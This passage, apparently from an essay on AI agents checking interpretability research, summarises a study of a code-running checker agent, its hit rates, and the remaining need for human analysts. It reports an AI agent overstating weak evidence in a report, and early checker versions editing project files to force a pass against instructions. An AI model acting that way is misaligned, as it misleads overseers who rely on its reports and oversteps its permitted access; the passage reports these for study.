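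Agents can do some of this checking too. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Code that checks interpretability research by running its code. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, and three of the authors checked the same projects by hand. The agent found 67 of the 87 failures that people found, and 51 more that they missed. It usually took less than half an hour for an AI-written project and about an hour for a human-written one, while people averaged 2.2 hours per project. The full agent agreed with the human checkers more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that could only read and not run code.

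Some of the failures were serious. In one report, an AI agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit, although the circuit on its own achieved −4.2% of the model's normal performance. In another project, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 73% as much damage as removing random components. Human-written projects had problems too, including missing code and a file that would not open.

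The checker also made mistakes. Early versions sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, until the researchers restricted its access. People caught 20 failures that the checker missed, including a figure reported as an average over a whole task when it came from only one part. The count of 51 extra failures may be too high, because the researchers recorded a failure if any of three runs reported one, which catches more real faults but also produces more false alarms.

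Agents therefore relieve part of the shortage of analysts. They can write the code, run the experiments and screen thousands of candidates. People have little left to do when a measurement can settle the question, such as whether a translated program makes the same moves as a network. But when an agent says what a component means, somebody has to decide which experiment could prove it wrong. Agents are weakest at designing, running and interpreting such experiments, so there is still a shortage of people to check these explanations.

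Better automated checking would reduce that work but not eliminate it. Suppose agents write 1,000 explanations and get 200 wrong. A checker that catches 77% of the errors, the same share as 67 out of 87, would still miss about 46. That may be acceptable in a first survey of a network, but a safety team that relies on one explanation has to test it separately.
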